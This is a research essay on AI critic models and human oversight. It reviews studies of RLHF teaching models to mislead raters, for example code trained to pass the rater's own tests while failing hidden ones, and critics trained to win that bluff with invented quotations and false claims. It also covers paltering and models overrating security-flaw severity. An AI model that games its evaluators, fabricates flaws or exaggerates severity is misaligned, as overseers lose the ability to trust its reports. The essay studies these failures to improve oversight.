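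Even if the two sets were the same, the comparison couldn't show whether critiques helped reviewers find errors or only persuaded them that errors existed. A reviewer who marks down an answer after reading a critique may have understood a real error or deferred to a confident claim. Reviewers here also had no planted bug to refer to, and contractors agree less about critiques when they lack one. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to either have someone who knows the right answers judge the ones reviewers marked down, or attach false critiques to answers known to be good and count how many reviewers believed them. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones.

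When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a CriticGPT critique as a first draft of their own review, the contractors often deleted some of the comments. But the contractors were writing long reviews, which gave them more opportunity to check the comments than a quick rating does.

### Training models to win approval

The experiments so far measure what raters accept, but not what a model learns from the raters. The best-known study of that learning is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs.

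For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

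Human raters then judged the model's answers from before and after training, and earned more for correct judgments. For questions the model got wrong both times, Wen and colleagues counted how often the raters accepted the wrong answer.

| Source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for story questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
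| Reward model for general chat | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest programming tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model had learned to get past the checks that people were likely to make. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. Its errors were easier to catch because its code was clearly organized.

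For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on a ground-truth reward, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed all the tests. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than under the approval reward. On the story questions, the models' arguments were not very convincing, and people often said they were unsure. So whether training makes errors persuasive depends on the reward.

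In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much the study shows about ordinary training. They examined the original code and found that it cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. Because the model being trained usually lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't recognize a correct answer, training could improve little except how good the argument sounded.

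Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Under the general reward model, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on something other than the missing text.

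In their correction, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. The programming result is also more reliable. Although the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that effect.

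Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that withholding the story from the reward model is realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs.

The dispute is about how much the judge can check, which also matters for critics. Training made the arguments more persuasive without improving accuracy when the judge had nothing to check them against, but accuracy was the better way to earn reward when the judge could see the story. A rater who reviews a code critique usually has all the code and can run it, which is closer to the corrected experiment. But the rater may be almost as unable as the original reward model to check a comment about how an unfamiliar library behaves or what an attacker might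 do. If approval training does make critics overstate, it should do so most in comments like these.

Applying these numbers to critics is risky for two reasons. A model that defends its own answer gains when the rater misses a flaw, whereas a critic gains when the rater believes there is one, and people may not be equally easy to fool in both directions. The raters also judged answers only as right or wrong. The study therefore supports the idea that training can teach a model to find and exploit gaps in what people check, but it provides no evidence on whether raters reward calling a flaw "critical" rather than "minor".

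*Machine Bullshit* (2025) extends the evidence to other kinds of misleading language. After approval training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Paltering is the closest of these to severity inflation. The rise in weasel words suggests that raters don't always favor certainty. For example, a comment that an error message "could potentially expose sensitive data" is both vague and alarming, and a rater would have trouble proving it wrong.

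### Newer studies of how people use AI judgments

Most of the models in these experiments are weak by current standards, and newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes. More recent studies have therefore tested whether people can still tell when a stronger AI's judgment is wrong. The results are mixed and depend a good deal on what people are shown.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web and reached its own verdict on each sentence. The researchers focused on 280 sentences the AI was least sure about. It was right about these 60.5% of the time, while people working without it were right 71.3% of the time, so people had good reason not to defer to it.

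People relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where it was right and no worse where it was wrong. The AI's confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, so people relied too much on its verdicts even though it wasn't exaggerating. Jain and colleagues also found that as people became more practiced at the task, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that most steered them toward an answer made them less accurate.

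For AI critics, this suggests that part of the problem is showing raters a conclusion at all. Raters can check a comment that quotes a line of code and gives an input that makes it fail, but they mostly have to trust a comment that only calls the line a critical vulnerability.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar but milder pattern on 122 questions that an AI had low confidence about. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. So the help did not make people less accurate on average, even though people who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more often than not.

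*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides the best evidence that raters can resist excessive criticism, because it includes judgments that were deliberately too harsh. Twelve people with teaching experience scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Of the 26 changes they kept for analysis, 17 were too harsh and 9 too generous.

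Participants gave a randomly chosen sound score a higher agreement rating than a randomly chosen altered one about 77% of the time (AUC 0.77), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Seeing the unaltered scores also reduced people's average error from 0.87 points to 0.73.

However, the conditions made the participants' task easier. They had watched the videos and scored them before they saw the AI's opinion, and the researchers had warned them that the assistant could be wrong. Dong and colleagues also kept only changes that a viewer could verify from the video. The result shows that people often notice undue harshness when the evidence is in front of them. It doesn't test claims that people can't check, which are the ones that matter for the premise.

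People who see the AI's opinion before forming their own may be easier to sway. In an exercise in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers received the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average was only slightly lower with the critique (5.25 versus 5.75), but the ratings were much closer together. With four people and one paper, this could easily be chance, though it would also be expected if the critique anchored everyone to the same view.

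Experts with clear instructions can also judge how serious a criticism is separately from whether it is correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged the AI models' criticisms to be more significant than those of the top-rated human reviewer, but less often correct. The human's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, and the rates for the three AI models were 6 to 10 percentage points lower.

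Even so, 60.0% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2, one of the three models, received a fully positive assessment, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human. A single overall score might favor the less accurate reviewer, perhaps rightly if its best points outweighed its extra errors. But the scientists could see this tradeoff because they had rated correctness and significance separately. A rater who only picks the better of two critiques cannot record that the most serious point in the chosen one was false.

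## What trained critics have done

The contractors who rated CriticGPT recorded false claims separately from their overall preference, so their ratings can show whether training on those preferences went along with more false claims or fewer. The results only partly fit the argument that training on approval may lead critics to overstate flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT made false and trivial complaints much more often than people did, but less often than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not trained specifically to criticize code.

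### How contractors compared the critiques

In each comparison, a contractor saw four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. The form asked six questions about each critique, with answers from 1 to 7 and 4 meaning "unsure":

- Did it point out a particular bug that someone had described in advance?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
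- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the others?

Contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a sample of each contractor's work, typically about 14%. The researchers relied on differences in ratings between critiques of the same code, because contractors ranked these more consistently than they scored critiques of different code.

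The critiques came from four sources: contractors working alone, ChatGPT, CriticGPT, and contractors who edited a CriticGPT draft. The table gives the results for programs in which an earlier rater had noticed a real mistake by ChatGPT. Ties count as half a win.

| Comparison | How often raters preferred it | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over contractors alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
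| Contractors with CriticGPT over contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

When a contractor had planted a bug in the code, raters preferred the models' critiques to critiques written by people more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some of the libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot.

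Contractors working alone produced by far the fewest nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, and ChatGPT produced the most. CriticGPT produced substantially fewer than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate "quite high". Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts fell between CriticGPT and contractors working alone. The paper presents these rates in charts, without exact figures.

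Raters usually preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's even though they contained many more false or trivial claims. This may be because CriticGPT also found more real problems. The edited drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, so raters who valued accuracy should have liked them more. Yet the edited drafts beat the contractors' own critiques 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the unedited ones. The difference could easily be chance, neither figure compares edited and unedited drafts directly, and editing may have made the critiques worse in some other way. Still, there is no sign that removing false claims won any extra approval, even though raters had been told to favor accuracy.

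### More claims, more bugs, more false alarms

Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They compare this to the tradeoff between precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the critic reports. A critic that reports every suspicion will catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms.

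Rewarding thoroughness can lead a critic to report flaws that don't exist, even if raters don't prefer alarming language. If raters penalize missing a severe bug more than including a false claim, the critic gets the highest ratings by reporting flaws it has little reason to believe in.

The rating form also makes long critiques look less accurate than short ones, because it records only whether a critique contains at least one fake problem. Suppose 10% of every critic's comments are false and the errors are independent. A critique with two comments then has a $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ chance of containing a fake problem, and one with six has a $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$ chance. Contractors working alone wrote fewer comments, so part of their advantage over the models may come from shorter critiques rather than greater care with each comment.

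### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues wanted to adjust this tradeoff without retraining the critic, which is the purpose of CriticGPT's search step, Force Sampling Beam Search. It uses the format of CriticGPT's critiques, in which each comment follows a highlighted passage of the answer. The search goes as follows:

1. Begin the critique with the marker that opens a highlight, which forces the model to pick a passage and comment on it. Generate four versions.
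2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the signal that ends each critique, along with any final paragraph that has no highlight, such as "these issues must be addressed". Add the opening marker again, so that the model must write another comment, and generate four continuations of each critique.
4. Keep the best two of these eight and repeat, for four rounds in all.
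5. Choose one critique from all 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates.

The earlier rounds use only the reward model's score. The final choice adds the length modifier times the number of highlighted passages, as in the scoring rule given above.

In effect, the length modifier, $\lambda$, is how much reward model score the developers will give up for one more highlight. Suppose one candidate critique has two highlights and a score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the totals (score plus $\lambda$ times the number of highlights) are 1.2 and 0.9, and the search picks the first. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and it picks the second. The totals are equal at $\lambda = 0.2$.

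The researchers tested CriticGPT at four settings, which gave an average of two, three, four or five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting as the standard. Higher settings produced more comprehensive critiques but also more spurious claims. Adding the same search and reward model to ChatGPT made its critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached high precision. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts made fewer spurious claims than the models alone at the same level of comprehensiveness.

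Forcing the model to open another highlight risks padding, because a critic that has run out of real problems must still comment on something. The search keeps the shorter candidates from earlier rounds, so it can discard the padded version at the end, but only if the reward model scores that version far enough below a shorter one. A large $\lambda$ makes this less likely.

McAleese and colleagues could measure how many false claims came with more comprehensive critiques, but they did not know which balance between the two would help raters most. To find out, they would ideally have collected a separate set of ratings with critiques from each setting and trained a new model on each set, but they considered this too expensive.

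### Why CriticGPT became more careful

CriticGPT was trained on human ratings, yet it produced fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT. If raters simply rewarded alarming critiques, the training should have led it to produce more. The standard version of CriticGPT combines reinforcement learning with the search, so its lower rate could come from either. But the version without the search was also more conservative than ChatGPT. It had much higher precision, though it could be less comprehensive on ChatGPT's natural mistakes.

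ChatGPT had also received more training than CriticGPT. CriticGPT without the search had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a more similar amount of training. This is fairly good evidence that training on ratings of critiques reduced false claims.

The reward model also seems to have given higher scores to accurate critiques. When CriticGPT searched for problems in answers that a rater had called "flawless", the researchers tried prioritizing answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores. This raised the chance of finding a real problem and lowered the rate of hallucinated ones. If the reward model had favored critiques just for being alarming, prioritizing by its scores would probably have had the opposite effect.

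This was far from pure approval training, however, because contractors had instructions to favor accuracy and usually had a planted bug to look for. The planted bugs may also have helped in a less obvious way. In each training comparison of code with a planted bug, the contractor ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions more highly than independent raters did, but this bias probably helped, because those descriptions were of a flaw that certainly existed.

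McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without the planted bugs, which is closer to the case in the simple argument. These critics did much worse in evaluations where GPT-4 imitated the human evaluators. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to, and that this made the reward model worse. But they report no nitpick or hallucination rates for these critics, so the experiment doesn't show whether approval without a known bug leads to exaggeration.

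OpenAI had also trained the baseline, ChatGPT, on human approval, mostly for other kinds of answers, and ChatGPT and CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint, or saved state of a model. The comparison therefore shows that training on ratings of critiques, usually made with a known bug in view, produced a more careful critic than training on ratings of ordinary chatbot replies. It can't show whether either kind of training made the model exaggerate more than it would have with no approval training. Without the search, CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so some of its caution may be narrowness.

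Contractors decided which bugs were hallucinated, so the hallucination rate left out any false claims that convinced them. The lower rate could mean that CriticGPT made fewer false claims, or that more of its false claims convinced the contractors. Training on contractors' ratings would encourage both. Contractors also agreed much less about whether a critique contained nitpicks than about whether it named a known bug.

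The form also had no question about severity, so CriticGPT could have become more accurate about which flaws exist while becoming more prone to overstate how much they matter. Its critique of the file-access function, with one serious flaw and several inflated ones, would fit that pattern, but a few printed examples can't establish a trend.

McAleese and colleagues ran one test in which they knew the right answer. They took hard competition problems, paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Contractors saw critiques of both solutions from an early critic without the search. The critiques did not significantly improve the contractors' choices. This could be because false criticism of the good solution was as convincing as true criticism of the bad one, or because the critiques were merely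 uninformative. The researchers think the critic couldn't find the bugs.

### When a nitpick is the safest thing to say

Human approval can also favor trivial criticisms without favoring alarming ones. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to predict whether a rater would call a critique helpful, and used its predictions to choose among critiques. In an appendix, they suggest that the model may mainly favor "nit-picky critiques rather than severe ones".

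The remark is a possible explanation for a disappointing result. Saunders and colleagues had pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. They tried to identify the honest one by generating several critiques of each summary and comparing the highest helpfulness scores, expecting the misleading summary to get the more helpful critique. Generating more critiques improved the method, but it never worked as well as the model's direct estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. They did not test whether nitpicking was the reason.

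The labels make it plausible that the model would favor minor flaws over major ones. Raters answered yes or no to whether a critique pointed out a legitimate shortcoming, so the model's score reflects the chance of a yes, not the importance of the flaw. Suppose a complaint about spelling has a 95% chance of a yes, and a complaint about a major factual error has a 70% chance because the rater may not be able to confirm it. The spelling complaint would score higher, even though its expected importance is 0.95 and the factual complaint's is 2.8 on the researchers' severity scale, where a Minor flaw counts as 1 and a Major one as 4.

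In one published sample, a summary of a news article contained "principals" where it should have had "principles". All five critiques concerned that word, and the highest-scoring one, at 0.73, simply gave the right spelling. A labeler rightly marked it helpful. For a summary about the coronavirus, a complaint that the last sentence was irrelevant scored 0.89, while one that the summary misstated the use of a Navy hospital ship scored 0.78. The researchers chose these samples at random, but two summaries are not enough to establish a general preference.

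Saunders and colleagues expect that a model trained to predict severity would help, but the severity judgments would have to come from people who had checked the flaw. If the score went up whenever the critic itself called a flaw severe, the critic could raise its score by calling everything severe. Saunders and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so any preference for nitpicks in their work lies in the model that scores critiques. But a critic trained to maximize such a score would be rewarded for filling its critiques with complaints that nobody could dispute.

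### False objections without critic training

Language models also raise false objections without being trained as critics. Elasky and colleagues measured how often this happened with ordinary models that were only given instructions for the role. For the programming tasks, the researchers told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution and warned that it would lose if it objected to a solution the judge found correct.

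Objections to correct answers made up 0.8% to 1.7% of the critics' decisions on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from example grids, and 3.0% to 10.7% on Code Contests, a set of competitive programming problems. These percentages are shares of all decisions, including those about wrong answers, where this error is impossible. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published rates, use more informative denominators.

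| Critic | Task | Wrongful objections, as a share of all decisions | Share of correct answers the critic objected to | Share of objections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code Contests | 3.0% | 4.4% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code Contests | 3.5% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code Contests | 10.7% | 16.4% | 33% |

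The last column is the most useful to a rater assessing an objection. When Qwen3.5-35B objected to a program, it was wrong about a third of the time. The puzzle figures are less reliable because they come from about 120 decisions per critic and only three wrongful objections in total.

Elasky and colleagues call these objections fabricated. In one programming case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the model that had written the program pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated its faulty trace. Among the wrongful programming objections whose transcripts the researchers reviewed, 65% to 85% followed this pattern. In a puzzle case, the critic inferred the right rule but misread a 6 in the answer as a 7, then declared the 7 an illegal color.

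The researchers attribute the difference between the tasks to how plausible a made-up explanation looks. A made-up rule for a puzzle conflicts with the puzzle's examples, but a made-up account of how a program runs looks convincing to anyone who doesn't run it. Different models did the two tasks, which could also explain some of the difference.

These results give a rough idea of how much false criticism to expect from critics that aren't rewarded for persuasive critiques. Approval training can't explain every hallucinated bug, because models whose critiques were never trained that way produce them too. But all five critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they objected to correct ones, and those endorsements made up 7% to 20% of their decisions. The figures cover only whether a critic agreed or disagreed, so they can't show whether it exaggerated the severity of a real flaw.

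### Critics trained to win

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the clearest case of training that made a critic bluff. Their critic earned more reward when a weaker model, acting as judge, rejected a math solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but late in training it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the solution had really skipped, but also to nitpick the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. The nitpicks sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

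After training, the critic behaved the same way whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only important flaws or to present the strongest case against the solution. When critiques could be up to 150 words long, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language.

The behavior got much worse when the judge could check less. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic relied mainly on what they call "audacious bluffs", which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solution had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

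The reward was the same in both experiments, but hallucinated flaws and overstated confidence became the critic's main strategy only when the judge was less able to check the critic's claims, as the argument predicts. Kenton and colleagues write that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also produced critics that exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

However, critics trained on human approval have a different incentive from Kenton's critic, which had a reason to attack even correct solutions. A rater who scores the critique itself can reward a critic for saying that it found nothing wrong. The descriptions of Kenton's critic also come from a partly automated reading of transcripts, with no count of how often it bluffed.

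The researchers also trained critics on the truth, using fixed solutions whose correctness they knew. One critic, rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, learned to do so accurately. Another, rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict, improved only slowly. Convincing a weak judge of the truth was harder to learn than attacking, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its feedback too noisy.

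*Critique-RL* (2025) also used verified correctness to train a critic. One model answered a question, the critic commented on the answer, and the first model revised it. In preliminary experiments, the critic's reward depended either on whether the revised answer was correct or on whether it improved on the original. These indirect rewards were not enough to train a satisfactory critic.

None of these truth-based rewards directly encourages a critic to describe severity accurately. A critic that calls a minor error fatal gets the same reward as one that calls it minor, as long as the verdict or revised answer is correct. Rewarding correctness would discourage some hallucinated bugs, but critics could still exaggerate the severity of real ones.

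A direct test of the approval argument would start two critics from the same checkpoint, train one on human approval and the other on verified correctness, and compare how severely each rates the same flaws. A limited search found no such experiment. Kenton and colleagues come closest, because they started all their critics from the same model and rewarded some for winning and others for being right. But their approval came from a language model, the two groups of critics worked under different conditions, and the reported comparison covers correct verdicts and persuasion, not stated severity.

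## Other reasons language models overrate severity

Language models overrate flaws even when they haven't been rewarded for critiques that raters accept. Inflated ratings, such as those CriticGPT gave to minor issues in the file-access function, are therefore weak evidence that approval training caused them. The clearest cases come from computer security, where researchers can compare a model's grades with those experts give on a published scale.

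### Grading bug bounty reports

Many companies and software projects run bug bounties, paying outsiders to report security flaws and usually paying more for severe ones. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested how well language models grade such reports. It used 240 public reports from the bug bounty platform Huntr, each with a severity score agreed on by the software's vendor and the person who found the flaw. The scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A score below 4 is Low, 4 to 6.9 is Medium, 7 to 8.9 is High, and 9 or above is Critical.

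Eight models scored the full reports under four prompting strategies, which varied in whether the prompt included a worked example ("few-shot") and whether it asked for step-by-step reasoning. One model reasons by default, so it was tested with only two of the strategies, for a total of 30 configurations.

The best configurations assigned the right level to 49.58% of reports, compared with 39.17% for answering "Medium" every time. Every configuration scored at least 45.4% of the reports too high, and the worst did so for 91.0%. Depending on the configuration, 5.0% to 41.6% of predictions were off by two or more levels. The strength of the bias varied, though. One configuration also scored 47.9% of reports too low, so its errors must have been nearly balanced.

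With few-shot prompts, each model graded at most ten reports Low and recognized at most one of the 25 Low reports. A simple word-counting classifier rated most reports Medium, so the wording of the reports doesn't force a high score. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on other reports and the vendors' agreed scores for them.

Most of the eight models are old. The strongest were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama 3.1, and the rest included GPT-3.5-turbo and several small models that a vendor could run on its own machines. Feng and colleagues argue that their findings will last because accuracy didn't rise with capability among these models, but that is weak evidence about how much stronger models will behave.

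### Three misreadings

To find out why the scores were too high, Feng and colleagues examined the models' explanations for four reports. CVSS assessors answer eight questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much confidential data the flaw exposes, and a fixed formula converts the answers into a score. The researchers could therefore see which answers were wrong, and they found three recurring mistakes.

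The models rated possible harm as if it were actual harm. In one report, a flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the reporter mentioned that someone could use it to plant login keys. The agreed score included no loss of confidentiality because the flaw itself discloses nothing. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality High. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files would let an attacker run code, which would expose data. That reasoning is plausible, but CVSS counts only the impact that the report substantiates.

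They also treated great harm as a sign that the attack had crossed a security boundary. The CVSS metric Scope records whether an exploit affects anything outside the control of the authority that governs the vulnerable software. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Word and those files fall under the same authority, so Scope is unchanged. All eight models rated it as changed, which switches the calculation to a formula that gives higher scores. A current frontier model got this right, possibly because it had memorized the example.

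Finally, the models treated missing information as the worst case, although CVSS treats a missing fact as unknown. They often noted that a report was incomplete and then raised the severity, which GPT-4o explicitly described as being conservative.

Four reports are enough to show that these mistakes happen, but nobody has counted them across all 240 reports, so it's unknown how much of the overrating each mistake explains.

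### Why a low rating is harder to justify

One plausible way to do serious damage is enough to justify a high severity rating, whereas a low rating implies that no such way exists. Bug reports rarely contain evidence for a low rating because they are written to describe what an attacker can do.

Suppose a flaw could lead to serious harm by five independent routes, and a reader of the report is 90% sure that each route is closed. The chance that all five are closed is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. To be 90% sure that a Low rating is right, the reader would need to be about 98% sure that each one is closed.

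Missing information explains why a careful assessor hesitates to call a flaw Low, but it doesn't fully explain why one would call it High. Low is still the best single guess, at 59%. An assessor who picks a higher grade anyway either considers underrating a flaw worse than overrating it, or has noticed a way the flaw could be serious without asking how likely that is.

### One flaw, five scores

Feng and colleagues also tried rewriting reports to make the misreadings less likely. One report described a web application that let users change an account's e-mail address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, read the original report and reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, although the reporter had never claimed that a takeover was possible. It rated the loss of both confidentiality and integrity High,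 for a score of 6.1.

Another copy of a model then sorted the report into fixed fields. One field described what the attacker gains, another described the effect the reporter's test had shown, and a third listed facts the report left open. A separate field, which didn't count toward the score, quoted the reporter's claims about consequences word for word. Given this version, Opus 5.5 still mentioned a possible takeover but rated both losses Low, and the score fell to 4.2.

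The CVSS formula shows that the rewriting changed more than those two answers. When Scope is unchanged, the score is the sum of an exploitability term and an impact term, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact term is

$$6.42 \times \left[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

where $C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 for High, 0.22 for Low and 0 for None. If availability is unaffected, lowering $C$ and $I$ from High to Low cuts the impact term from 5.18 to 2.51. That alone would have brought the score down to about 3.5. Since the model arrived at 4.2, it probably judged some other aspect of the flaw more severely on the second reading.

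The wording of the rewrite also mattered. The model gave a score of 2.4 based on an earlier version, which stated outright that the reporter did not claim a takeover.

The experts' scores differed by more than the model's own did. The US government's National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 3.5, while the vendor and reporter on Huntr had agreed on 8.1, a score that does include the takeover. The model's 6.1 is too high by the database's score and too low by Huntr's, which the benchmark treats as correct. The two sources disagreed on three of the four rewritten reports, each scoring higher at least once, so some of what the study counts as error is disagreement between people.

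### How current models compare with experts

*Prompting the Priorities* (2025), like *Narratives Mislead*, found an upward bias in somewhat older models. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek recommended too urgent a response to security flaws more often than they recommended the right one. Gemini was right more often than it erred in either direction, and it understated urgency more than the others did. The study suggests that the models may default to cautious answers, or that their training data overrepresents high-impact flaws.

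The most detailed evidence on 2026 models concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has used to search open-source software for security flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model agreed closely with the security experts Anthropic hired to check its findings. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave results for a much larger set of findings, most of which outside security firms had reviewed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers an analysis by Echo, a software security company, of 27 findings listed in the public catalog of vulnerabilities.

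| Source | Findings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 198 reports | Experts chose the same severity for 89% and were within one level for 98% |
| Anthropic | 1,752 findings the model rated High or Critical | 90.6% were real flaws, and 62.4% were really High or Critical |
| Help Net Security | 27 cataloged findings | The model overrated 13 and underrated 1 |

The first result shows that a current model can grade severity much as experts do, but the conditions were favorable. Most of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, which a testing tool can confirm automatically. The model could also run the software to check suspected bugs, and a second copy of the model then judged whether each bug was "real and interesting", which removed trivial ones.

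In Anthropic's larger set, 493 of the 1,587 real flaws, or about 31%, were less severe than High. But the reviewers checked only findings that the model had rated High or Critical, so they could not find flaws it had wrongly rated Medium or Low. If the reviewed findings were representative, about 1,745 of all 6,202 findings rated High or Critical would be real but overrated. The model rated another 16,817 findings Medium or Low. If about a tenth of those should have been rated higher, the model would have underrated about as many findings as it overrated.

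Echo's 27 findings give some sign of a real upward bias. Only one of the model's eight Critical ratings held up, but Critical is the top rating, so any error there had to be an overrating. Among the other 19 findings, where the model could have erred either way, it overrated six and underrated one. The sample is small, though, and severe flaws are rarer than mild ones, so even an unbiased grader's High ratings would include more flaws that were actually Medium than actually Critical.

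Two of the downgrades show what the model missed. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks, as Critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. Temporal's developers scored it 2.3, or Low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage system, as Critical. An outside firm rated it High, and MinIO settled on Medium. That attack requires a top-level credential and only lets the attacker read data. These requirements depend on how people set up and use the software, which is hard to learn from source code.

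Developers may be able to correct much of the problem. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* states that, while testing its security scanner, the company cut the rate of findings with over-reported severity by more than 90% and false positives by more than 50%. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security* documentation, the scanner builds a description of the threats each project faces and tests likely flaws before reporting them. That would supply some of the missing context. But the announcement gives no starting rate and doesn't separate the effect of context from that of other improvements.

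### What happened at curl

Bug bounties give people a reason to exaggerate, and AI has made exaggerating easier. curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, gave this pay scale as the reason that "every report is labeled critical". He described people asking an AI to find a problem and make it "sound really horrible". In these cases the model exaggerated because the user asked it to.

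curl ended its bounty in January 2026. In a project document that TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, the developers wrote that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. In early February, Stenberg saw little sign that stopping the payments had helped. Made-up reports had nearly vanished by that spring, but AI tools were improving over the same months, so the timing can't show which change was responsible.

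In November 2026, after curl had stopped paying for vulnerability reports, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for security flaws in open-source projects, sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner had examined the code itself, so no bounty hunter's account could have skewed its ratings. It rated one finding Medium and the other 44 Low. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of them Low, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining finding had the problem backward, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

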